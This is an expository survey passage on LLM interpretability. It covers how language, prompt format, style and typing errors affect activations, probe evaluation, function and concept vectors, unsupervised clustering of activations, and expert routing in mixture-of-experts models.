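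The direction also switched Russian, Greek and Thai to Latin letters. When reversed, it sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic and French towards Arabic script, so it seems to represent a general contrast between Latin and other scripts. In a dataset with many scripts, an analyst might easily mistake such a direction for a difference between languages.

### How much ten directions capture

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, weakened the language component of activations in the middle layers of ten models and restored it near the output. Average accuracy on maths problems in 11 languages rose for all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. They concluded that language-specific information interferes with the models' reasoning.

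In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions removed in this way encode the language, and whether removing them helps. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two sets of math problems in the same 11 languages. MATH contains competition problems machine-translated from English, and MGSM contains 250 professionally translated school problems. For each problem, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt.

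They estimated the language directions in two ways:

- MEAN-SVD, which Zhao and colleagues also used, averages the activations for each language and finds the main directions along which these means differ. Eleven means can differ along at most ten directions.
- DIFFPCA compares translations of the same problem. It subtracts the mean of a problem's 11 versions from each version, scales the remainders to unit length, and runs PCA on the remainders from all problems. It can produce more than ten directions.

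To test the directions, Punglia and colleagues took the difference v between the activations for one problem in two languages. The captured fraction is

‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

where the columns of U are the estimated directions, at right angles and of unit length. If v is (3, 4) and U contains only the first axis, for example, the fraction is 9/25, or 36%. The researchers averaged it over all problems and all 55 pairs of languages.

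Ten directions captured the least around the middle of each model, at 51–67% of its depth. The table shows each model's results at that depth. The researchers estimated the directions from MATH problems and tested them on other MATH problems and on MGSM.

| Model | MEAN-SVD, MATH | MEAN-SVD, MGSM | DIFFPCA, MATH | DIFFPCA, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 30% | 48% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 45% | 61% | 46% |
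| R1-Distill-7B | 46% | 24% | 49% | 30% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 42% | 33% | 48% | 40% |

If the additive picture were exact, translating any problem from English to Thai would shift the activation by the same vector. That vector would be the difference between the two language means, and MEAN-SVD would capture all of the difference between translations. It captured 42–59% on new MATH problems, so the other 41–58% depends on the problem. Some of this may come from wording and translation errors rather than from how the model represents language.

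Ordinary PCA, which doesn't use language labels, captured slightly more of the translation differences on MGSM than MEAN-SVD, though less than DIFFPCA. Its first ten components captured 27% in R1-Distill and 35% in GLM-Z1. A hundred random directions captured only 3% in Qwen2.5. The largest components of multilingual data therefore contain much of the language difference. Capturing a large fraction of that difference doesn't show that a direction is specific to language.

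### Frozen and retrained probes

Punglia and colleagues next removed the directions and tested whether a linear probe could still identify the language. A frozen probe is trained on the original activations and tested on the edited ones, so a fall in accuracy shows that it relied on the removed directions. A retrained probe is fitted to the edited activations, so its accuracy shows whether information about the language is still available.

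The table gives the accuracy on MGSM after the removal of ten directions from a middle layer. Chance is about 9%.

| Model | Frozen, MEAN-SVD removed | Frozen, DIFFPCA removed | Frozen, ordinary PCA removed | Retrained, any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 44% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 30% | 19% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 95% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 34% | 49% | 29% | 100% |

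The retrained probe's accuracy never fell below 99.7%, whichever layer the researchers edited and however many directions they removed, up to 100. With only the frozen probe, the edit would have seemed to erase most of the language information in three of the models. Removing ordinary principal components lowered the frozen probe's accuracy about as much as removing the language directions did, so even that drop isn't specific to language.

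Part of the explanation is that the directions came from MATH and the probe's data came from MGSM. Ten MEAN-SVD directions span every difference between the 11 language means in MATH, so removing them makes those means identical. The MGSM means differ from the MATH means, so some distance between them remains after the removal, and even a small distance can be enough for a probe to identify the language. An analyst who uses directions from one dataset to remove language from another should therefore retrain the probe before concluding that the language is gone.

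### Right answers in the wrong language

Punglia and colleagues tried 37 variants on Qwen2.5-7B to see how such edits affect answers. They measured accuracy, fidelity (the share of answers in the language of the problem) and joint accuracy (the share of answers both correct and in that language).

| Edit | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| MEAN-SVD, ten directions | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
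| MEAN-SVD, one direction | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The variant with the highest accuracy, in the second row, gained three points but answered almost a fifth of the problems in the wrong language. Only three of the 37 variants improved joint accuracy. The best of these, in the last row, gained 1.6 points, but the researchers chose it using the same problems on which they report the gain.

A limit of 512 tokens per answer complicates the comparison. Without any edit, 79% of Telugu answers reached the limit. A model that switches to English, which usually needs fewer tokens, might score higher simply because it finishes more answers.

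Zhao and colleagues had already found that stronger removal, or removal in the upper layers, makes models drift towards English. They avoided most of this by restoring the component near the output, and reported slightly higher fidelity for Qwen2.5-7B. But they tuned the removal strength separately for each language, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

Punglia and colleagues also reproduced the trade-off without editing activations, by leaving each problem in its original language but translating the worked examples and the cue for the answer into English. Over nine languages, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 1.8 points while its fidelity fell by 65. GLM-Z1's accuracy rose by 6.5 points and its fidelity fell by 77. So a gain in accuracy after an edit doesn't show that language was interfering with the model's reasoning, because the edit may have moved the model towards a language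 in which it does better.

An explicit instruction can prevent the switch to the wrong language, however. When the researchers kept the English examples but told GLM-Z1 to answer in the language of the problem, joint accuracy rose from about 15% to 72%, similar to the 70–74% it reached with prompts entirely in that language.

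## Prompt format and style of wording

People can give a language model the same task as an instruction, a few worked examples or a multiple-choice question, and they can word each of these in many ways. These choices change the activations even within one language. The activations seem to change most when the format alters the kind of answer the model must give next, and much less when only the template around the same text differs.

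### Function vectors

Much of the evidence comes from function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A function vector is a sum of attention-head outputs that makes a model perform a task when added to the residual stream. For example, adding the function vector for antonyms leads the model to answer the bare prompt "fast:" with "slow". A function vector contains only a few of the many terms that sum to an activation.

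Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe how to compute one:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:". For each head a, average the output at the last token over these prompts, which gives ā.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer show what the task is.
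3. In a shuffled prompt p, replace the output of one head with its average ā, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer y rises: effect(a) = P(y | p, with a set to ā) − P(y | p)
4. Average this effect over many prompts and tasks, keep the heads with the largest effects (often 20), and add up their averages ā for the task in question.

Step 3 uses activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity with values recorded on another input. The step selects heads by how much they influence the answer, regardless of what else their outputs contain.

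### Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

If function vectors represented only the task, they would be the same in every prompt format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this with seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats, which were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The study ran 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total, through two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It computed a vector for each prompt by summing the selected heads' outputs.

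For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. In the largest Llama model, vectors from prompts of the same format type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found that the vectors from multiple-choice prompts lie close together whether the prompts ask for antonyms or categories.

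The two formats differ in more than layout. An open-ended prompt requires a word, while a multiple-choice prompt ends with an opening bracket and requires a letter. Since patching selects heads that influence the next token, it should favour heads that distinguish between these two kinds of answer. The near-orthogonality shows that function vectors combine the concept with the form of the answer, but a purely visual change of layout might not have the same effect.

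### Finding heads that keep the concept

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent the concept in the same way in every format. They used representational similarity analysis, which an earlier section described as a way to compare two networks. It can also compare a single head with an ideal pattern. Suppose that the outputs of an invented head for four prompts have these cosine similarities:

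| | Antonym, open-ended | Antonym, multiple-choice | Plural, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, multiple-choice | 0.8 | | |
| Plural, open-ended | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Plural, multiple-choice | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The ideal pattern for a head that represents only the concept is a similarity of 1 for the two pairs with the same concept and 0 for the other four. The head's score is the rank correlation between its similarities and this pattern. This head's two highest similarities, 0.8 and 0.7, are for the two same-concept pairs, so it scores 0.83. This is the maximum possible in this example because the ideal pattern contains ties.

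A head that groups prompts by format might instead have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 for pairs in the same format, 0.2 and 0.1 for pairs with the same concept, and 0.05 and 0 for pairs that share neither. Its concept score would be 0.

Opiełka and colleagues (2025) gave every head a concept score over all 1,050 prompts and summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to form what they call concept vectors. These vectors mostly grouped the prompts by concept, but the prompt format also affected them. The vectors for one concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The study found no such stable vector for "previous" and "next" in a sequence.

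The heads behind the two kinds of vector sit at similar depths but are mostly different. In three of the four models, the top ten heads for each kind had none in common, and in the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, they had one. The researchers still found the function-vector heads when they recorded outputs on open-ended prompts and patched them into multiple-choice ones.

It is hardly surprising that concept vectors group prompts by concept, because the researchers selected the heads for exactly this property. A more independent test is whether the vectors influence answers in the same way whichever format they come from. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that contained examples of two tasks, such as antonyms followed by translations into French. The models normally continued with the translation. The researchers then added an antonym vector and recorded which token's probability rose most. For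 the word "salty", the largest Llama model gave these results:

| Format from which the vector came | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | Start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice, English | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the punctuation of a multiple-choice answer. Concept vectors pushed it towards the English antonym in all three cases. Across all concepts, however, they had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format, and almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. They seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, but not to start one.

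### Do instructions and examples evoke the same representation?

Researchers disagree on whether a model represents a task the same way when it reads an instruction as when it reads examples. Davidson and colleagues extended the function-vector method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They replaced the method's shuffled examples with texts that don't describe the task, including Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without any instruction from below 20% to above 50%.

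But most of these heads were not the ones that mattered for examples. Of the 20 most influential heads for each format, the two formats shared seven in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and four in those with 8 billion. (Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average, so the overlap is small but not accidental.) Heads selected with instructions were fairly useful for building a vector from examples, but heads selected with examples were less useful for building one from instructions.

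Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either alone, which Davidson and colleagues take as evidence that the vectors contain different information. This is weaker evidence than the head counts, because in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much as adding both.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models Davidson and colleagues studied. They translated each head's output into words by treating it as the model's final activation and listing the tokens it would make most likely. For some heads, these words described the task. For "The capital city of Japan is", one head in layer 16 produced "cities" and "towns". It also did so when the prompt was a list of countries and capitals without the word "city",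 so it wasn't just copying from the instruction.

Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. Prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared 73% of them, averaged over 17 simple tasks. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten tokens matched a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts. Similar tasks also shared many heads, so a shared head doesn't by itself mean a shared representation. The layer-16 head, for instance, produced "companies" when the task was to name a product's manufacturer.

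In a more informative patching experiment, the researchers recorded the heads' average outputs in one format and inserted them into a prompt that doesn't specify a task, such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not help. Depending on the task, patching recovered between 10% and 90% of the performance.

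The two findings are compatible because the studies selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues looked for the most influential heads in each format, so they could miss a head that contributes moderately in both. Yang and colleagues looked for heads whose output describes the task in words, so they would miss any that represent it in another way. A model may well contain a signal common to both formats and others specific to one. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that no common representation exists, and Yang and colleagues describe the one they found as only part of the mechanism.

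Even a shared signal can vary in strength with the wording. Yang and colleagues found that prompts the model answered correctly activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts it answered incorrectly. Strengthening these heads' outputs corrected some of the wrong answers. In other cases, an ambiguous example triggered a competing task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered with a country, although the intended task was to name the producer.

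These studies don't show whether the format or the task will dominate when an analyst compares whole activations. They all examined selected heads, and none measured how much of the total variance comes from each.

### The same stories in different wrappings

Directions change far less when a change in format affects only what surrounds a text. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, in models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. For every pair, two other language models wrote 1,000 stories about each side, in five languages and ten genres. The researchers averaged the activations over each story's tokens, excluding the first 50, and subtracted the mean for one side from the mean for the other.

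They repeated this with the story in five formats: as plain text, after a description of the contrast, as a user's message, as an assistant's reply to a short request, and as a reply to a request that contained the description. Between any two formats, the directions for the same pair had an average cosine similarity of about 0.90 to 0.98. The lowest values come from comparisons that also changed the model, because the researchers used the base version for plain text and the instruction-tuned version for conversations.

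This doesn't contradict the near-orthogonal function vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues read the activations on the story itself, which is identical in every format, while Opiełka and colleagues read them at the point where the model is about to answer. Subtraction also makes a large difference. If a format shifts every activation by the same vector d, then

(m₁ + d) − (m₂ + d) = m₁ − m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean activations for the two sides of a pair. The direction stays the same however large d is. Stable directions are therefore good news for an analyst who uses matched pairs, but they don't show that the activations themselves barely change. In a dataset that mixes formats, PCA and clustering would still be exposed to d.

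The small changes that remained lay mostly within the same small set of directions for hundreds of different concepts. For every pair of opposites, Scherbakov and colleagues subtracted the direction in one format from the direction in another. (At a cosine similarity of 0.95, this difference is about a third as long as the directions themselves.) Ten principal components held 71–75% of the squared length of these differences. If the changes had been equally likely in all directions, ten components would have held only 0.2–0.3%.

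The researchers also report that a concept moved in similar directions under two different changes of format, with a cosine similarity of 0.47–0.59. This is weak evidence if both changes start from the same format, because otherwise unrelated changes would have a similarity of about 0.5 just from sharing a starting point.

Some concepts had more stable directions than others across the three conversation formats. The table gives the average agreement between formats, where 1 means identical directions.

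| Pair of opposites | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting / tormenting | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.967 |
| Physical violence / physical safety | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.967 |
| Formality / casualness | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.968 |
| Median of all 1,036 pairs | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Verbosity / terseness | 0.933 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Working backward from the goal / only forward from the givens | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.894 |

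Directions for emotions, moral conduct and physical harm hardly changed. The least stable directions were for concepts about how someone produces or presents an answer, such as reasoning procedures, verbosity and stating assumptions. The same concepts tended to be unstable in all three model families.

Scherbakov and colleagues attribute this to register, the style of language suited to a situation. They argue that a new wrapping changes the text's register, so the directions that encode register rotate too. But formality, the most obvious example of register, is one of the six most stable pairs. A narrower explanation fits the data better. The conversation formats turn the story into a request or a reply, which may mainly affect concepts that describe how to reply.

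Which model wrote the text mattered more than the prompt format around it. Directions computed from the two writer models' stories had a similarity of only about 0.87. Random halves of the data, which contain just as many stories, had a similarity above 0.99, so the gap comes from the writers, not chance. Directions computed from one language and from the remaining languages had a similarity of about 0.95. A direction from one writer's stories still separated the two sides of a pair in the other's almost perfectly. If an analyst generates test prompts with a single model, the resulting direction can therefore work very well on other texts and still be partly specific to that model's style.

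### Sentence structure and meaning

Style also includes sentence structure. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tried to separate structure from meaning in the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They collected about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, covering 96 sequences of parts of speech. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same sequence but unrelated meanings.

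For each sentence, the researchers averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence. Because the meanings differ, they should mostly cancel out and leave the structure, S. They also averaged the vectors of the sentence's translations into six languages, which should leave the meaning, T. To remove the structure from a sentence vector x, they subtracted its component along S:

x − (x · S / ‖S‖²) S

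They removed the meaning in the same way, using T. They then tested whether a linear classifier could still identify the part-of-speech sequence, and measured how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three most similar candidates. The table shows the best result over all layers.

| Removed from each sentence | Sequence identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Its structure | 10% | 90% |
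| Its meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Structure of a random other sequence | 81% | 85% |
| Meaning of a random other sentence | 85% | 83% |

Removing either structure or meaning left the other intact, and removing structure even made paraphrases easier to find. Structure and meaning therefore lie along largely separate directions. Another measure is based on how well the nearest neighbours of sentences match those of their paraphrases. Removing structure lowered this measure noticeably in the middle layers, whereas removing meaning hardly affected the corresponding measure for structure. The measures thus agree that structure survives the removal of meaning, but disagree on whether meaning survives the removal of structure.

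Structure accounted for more of the vectors' squared length in the early layers, and meaning accounted for more in the middle layers. Together they accounted for at most about 40%. The rest may include the effects of individual words, as well as structure and meaning that a simple average doesn't capture.

The pooling method also affected how much structure and meaning influenced similarity. Sentences with the same structure were more alike when the researchers concatenated the last few tokens' vectors, which preserves word order, than when they averaged them. Paraphrases, which often use a different word order, were more alike after averaging. Averages from the middle layers are therefore better for comparing prompts by meaning, at least for sentences this short. The study doesn't show how much structure matters in prompts of several paragraphs.

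### Typing errors

Typing errors have a large but local effect on activations. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) replaced single letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard in 100 prompts and compared the activations with those for the correct text, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. At the token with the error, the activation rotated by 43–56° on average, while its length stayed about the same. Much of this rotation is expected because the error replaces the token with a different one, and the activation contains the token's identity.

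David and colleagues measured the rotation in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the last-token activations of two different prompts are 34.6° apart on average. About ten tokens after the change, the rotation was below 15% of its original size. Its effect on last-token pooling therefore depends on how close the change is to the end of the message.

| Change | Tokens before the end | Rotation at the end |
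|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letter | 10 | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Question mark replaced by full stop | 1 | 7.9° |
| Question mark replaced by slash | 1 | 26.4° |

Rotating a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip by 2R sin(θ/2). By this formula, a wrong letter ten tokens before the end of a prompt shifts the activation by about 2% of the squared distance between two different prompts, which would hardly show up in PCA. Replacing the final question mark with a slash shifts it by 59%, although the request is the same. Two errors close together have about 1.6 times the effect of one.

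Scattered typing errors thus add little variance to last-token activations, but the final characters of a prompt matter more. If some prompts in a dataset end with a question mark and others with a full stop or a bracket, their last-token vectors can differ for that reason alone. Because questions and commands tend to end differently, this is easy to mistake for a difference between tasks. Giving every prompt the same ending, such as a fixed sentence after the user's text, avoids most of this problem. It also means the activations are read further from any errors at the end of the user's message.

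## Which groups appear when activations are clustered without labels

Language, position, length and format can produce more variance in activations than the task does, and clustering without labels may group activations by any of them. Researchers have found clusters that match languages, kinds of words, tasks and ways of solving a maths problem. Which of these appear depends largely on which numbers the researchers cluster and how they prepare those numbers first.

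### The steps of a clustering analysis

An analyst first chooses a vector to represent each text. This is usually a pooled activation, which can depend strongly on the text's length. Other options include the outputs of attention heads and each component's effect on the answer.

Normalising every vector to unit length, like using cosine similarity, doesn't correct for a factor that changes the vectors' direction. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is a stronger correction, but it wouldn't be enough in the two-axis example from the first section, where language shifts axis 1 by 10 units either way and the task shifts axis 2 by 1. Both axes would then have the same variance, but k-means with two clusters would still split the texts by language instead of task. This is because splitting by language leaves only 1% of the variance on axis 1 inside the clusters, while the best split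 along axis 2 leaves 32% of the variance there.

Many analysts then reduce the vectors to their 20 or so largest principal components. This speeds up clustering and removes noise, but it also removes any information about the task that lies in the smaller components.

K-means also needs a number of clusters, k. A common way to choose it is the silhouette score. For each point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b(i) its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

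s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

The silhouette score s(i) is close to 1 for a point deep inside a well-separated cluster, about 0 for one on the border, and negative for one that lies closer to another cluster. The analyst averages s(i) over all points for several values of k and keeps the k with the highest average. In the two-axis example, two clusters score about 0.9 because the languages lie far apart. Four clusters, which would also split the texts roughly by task, score only about 0.4. The analyst therefore keeps the two clusters, which contain no information about the task.

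Finally, the analyst compares the clusters with known labels, often using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It counts pairs of texts. Let N be the number of all pairs, C the number in the same cluster, L the number with the same label, and S the number with both in common. Then

ARI = (S − E) / ((C + L)/2 − E), where E = C · L / N

E is the expected value of S if the clusters were unrelated to the labels. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance match. In the example, the two language clusters have an ARI of 1 with language and 0 with task. The four-cluster solution has an ARI of 0.23 with task. Even if its clusters separated the tasks perfectly, the ARI would be only 0.5, because each task would still occupy two clusters. A low ARI can therefore mean that the clusters are finer than the labels. It also doesn't indicate which property the clusters follow, so it makes sense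 to calculate the index for language, length and format as well.

The groups that appear also depend on the clustering algorithm. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) grouped prompts in several languages by their SAE latents in Gemma-2 models. Connecting each prompt to its nearest neighbours and looking for densely connected groups recovered the languages more reliably than standard clustering methods did.

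### Approach and topic in maths solutions

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, used a pipeline of this kind to test whether models group maths problems by topic, such as algebra or geometry, or by the approach they take to solving them. Eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters each solved 3,800 problems from five collections. The researchers then ran each solution through the model again and recorded three numbers for every component:

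- the average absolute value of its activations over the solution's tokens
- the root mean square of those activations
- the first number multiplied by the relative size of the component's gradient, as a rough measure of its importance

These vectors describe how active each component is but not the direction of its activations, so two solutions could produce completely different activations of the same size and get the same vector.

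The researchers scaled the vectors to unit length, reduced them to 20 dimensions, scaled them again and ran k-means separately for each model and collection. They tried 5 to 12 clusters and kept the number with the highest silhouette score. For the competition problems in MATH, that number was 5 in all eight models. This was the smallest number allowed, so fewer clusters might have scored higher.

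The clusters rarely matched topics. In the two collections of competition problems, only one of 86 clusters drew more than 70% of its problems from a single topic. Over all collections, the adjusted Rand index between clusters and topics was 0.10, compared with 0.38 when the same pipeline was applied to the words of the solutions. One activation cluster contained problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, all of which the model had solved by turning the conditions into equations and eliminating variables.

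Goudarzi and colleagues tested the clusters in three ways. The first compared their silhouette scores with those of 200 random partitions into groups of the same sizes. The clusters scored higher in all 40 combinations of model and collection, but their average score was a modest 0.20. This is weak evidence of real groups, because k-means clusters also score higher than random partitions on Gaussian data with no groups, as an earlier section described.

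For the second test, two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, judged the five solutions closest to each cluster's centre. A cluster passed if at least four of the five shared a specific approach, not just a topic. The judges passed 82% and 77% of the clusters, but only 6% and 11% of control groups. But the controls were random solutions from several other clusters, which should have less in common than five solutions from the centre of any tight cluster, whatever that cluster is based on. Having the judges rate the clusters based on words too would have been more informative.

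The third test is the strongest because it changes the approach while keeping the problem the same. The researchers wrote two paraphrases of each of 50 problems, along with prompts that asked for different valid approaches. Across the eight models, 60–96% of problems landed in at least two clusters when the requested approach changed. In seven models, 70–84% of the paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as the original wording, but in Mistral-7B only 48% did.

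The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts problems and the second counts single prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 72% of paraphrases stayed in the same cluster. If a problem's two paraphrases change cluster independently, at least one of them would change for 1 − 0.72² = 48% of problems, which is not far below the 64% for changes of approach. In Ministral-8B the corresponding figures are 33% and 94%, a much larger difference.

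Solution length might explain part of the result. Checking every case usually takes more text than solving an equation, so solutions that use different approaches also tend to differ in length. Length probably affects the gradient too, because the researchers average the loss over all the tokens of a solution, and random variation cancels out more in a longer average. Goudarzi and colleagues report no control for length. Their results show that these vectors follow how the model writes its solution more than the topic, but not whether this is due to the method of reasoning or some simpler property of the text.

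### Formal tasks and the rest

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, clustered whole tasks while studying how rounding a model's weights affects its accuracy. They ran 22 tasks through nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they recorded every attention head's activation and subtracted that head's mean over all tasks. They then compared the tasks by cosine similarity and merged the most similar ones step by step.

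The silhouette score was clearly highest for two clusters. In every model, one cluster contained the formal tasks, such as completing sequences of brackets, applying newly defined operators and following simple algorithms, and the other contained nearly everything else. Five clusters scored somewhat lower but were the finest division that stayed stable across the models:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
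| Formal tasks | Balancing brackets, logic puzzles, algorithms |
| Short completions | Choosing the more plausible cause, resolving a pronoun |
| Reading comprehension | Answering questions about a passage |
| Factual recall | Quiz questions, facts from Wikidata |
| Multiple choice | School science questions, choosing the likeliest continuation |

These groups closely resemble human task categories, but some tasks fell into unexpected groups. Identifying the language of a text clustered with the formal tasks in seven of the nine models. Hu and Ramachandran suggest that the models process it as pattern matching. One set of common-sense questions clustered with seven different combinations of tasks across the nine models.

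Subtracting the mean and averaging help the task stand out. The subtraction removes what all the tasks share, and the averaging removes the variation between prompts, which would probably be much larger than the variation between tasks. But other properties that differ consistently between tasks remain. Reading comprehension prompts all contain a passage, so they are long, while formal tasks contain many symbols and unusual sequences of characters. Language identification also uses text that looks unlike ordinary English, which could explain why it clusters with the formal tasks just as well as pattern matching does. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same tasks at different lengths and in different formats.

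The choice of components mattered as well. Adding feed-forward neurons to the vectors made the clusters less distinct in eight of the nine models.

### Clusters based on effects and on single tokens

Clusters matched human-defined tasks most closely when the vectors described which parts of a model affect its answer. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied circuits, which are small subnetworks that can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. For every prompt, they estimated how much each connection between two components contributed to the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to a slightly altered prompt. They kept the smallest set of connections that accounted for 99% of the total contribution, marked each connection as present or absent, reduced the resulting vectors to 20 dimensions and clustered them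 with k-means.

One dataset for GPT-2 mixed two tasks: completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and continuing a repeated sequence. A statistic that compares the clusters with those in data without groups gave seven as the number of clusters. Four contained only the first task and three only the second. In the other two mixtures of tasks, each cluster also contained only one task.

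These tasks are easy to separate because their prompts come from fixed templates and look nothing alike. Rai and colleagues therefore checked whether the clusters reflect different computations, by finding a circuit for each cluster and running the model with only that circuit active. In the GPT-2 dataset, circuits from sequence clusters reproduced the model's behaviour on sequences but almost none of it on sentences, and circuits from sentence clusters did the reverse. Circuits from random groups of prompts reproduced the model's behaviour on both tasks.

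Within a single task, the clusters were less informative. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit worked on the other, and the clusters separated the variants well. In the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. The researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which an analyst without labels could not do.

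Clustering the activations of individual tokens naturally gives word classes rather than tasks, since each vector belongs to one token. Recursive k-means, which splits each cluster repeatedly, divides the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B into groups such as verbs, adjectives, place names and biomedical terms when the first token is left out and the mean subtracted. People can recognise many of these groups even with only 64 clusters. Some of the finer splits mean little, however, with "is" and "was" appearing on both sides.

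The main differences between these studies lie in the vectors:

| Clustered items | Contents of each vector | Main groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in several languages | SAE latents | Languages |
| Maths solutions | Size of activations and gradients in each component | Approaches |
| Tasks | Head activations minus their mean over tasks | Formal tasks and the rest |
| Prompts from mixed tasks | Effect of each connection on the answer | Tasks |
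| Single tokens | Residual stream | Word classes and subjects |

A nuisance factor that changes activations without changing the answer has a large influence on the residual stream but almost none on a vector of effects. This probably helps Rai and colleagues' method find tasks. The method needs a correct answer and an altered version for every prompt, so it uses more human knowledge than clustering raw activations does.

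### Expert routing as a learned grouping

Mixture-of-experts models sort activations into groups as part of their normal operation. In these models, many smaller networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward part of a layer. A router multiplies each token's activation h by a matrix P to get one score per expert. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, which saves computation.

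K-means assigns points in much the same way. The squared distance from h to a cluster centre c is ‖h‖² − 2c · h + ‖c‖². Because ‖h‖² is the same for every centre, the nearest centre is the one with the largest value of c · h − ‖c‖²/2, which is also a weighted sum of the coordinates of h plus a constant. But k-means forms its groups by minimising distances within clusters, whereas training adjusts the router to improve the model's predictions and usually also to spread tokens evenly over the experts.

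Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from a simple consequence of this design. For any two activations h₁ and h₂,

‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any vector. Similar activations must therefore get similar scores. The researchers proved a tighter version that uses only the main directions of the data, and confirmed the pattern in five models. The reverse doesn't hold, since two very different activations can get the same scores if they differ only in directions that P ignores.

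Routers can learn to ignore a large nuisance direction. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector μ and a part that varies. If μ raises the scores of certain experts, they receive too many tokens. Wang and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that a penalty on uneven use of experts pushes the router towards giving μ the same score for every expert. Adding the same amount to all scores doesn't change which are highest, so μ no longer affects the choice, much as if the router had subtracted the mean. The router in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a penalty, suppressed the shared direction in later layers, but the router in Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without the penalty, did not.

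### Domain, token or syntax

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the router in its model mostly followed the identity of the token. The ending "ed", for example, went to the same few experts whatever the word. Many researchers had hoped that each expert would handle one domain, such as medicine or code. Maths and code did seem to have a preferred expert, but this was the expert for "=", "and" and line breaks, which are common in both. Routing also varied with language and position.

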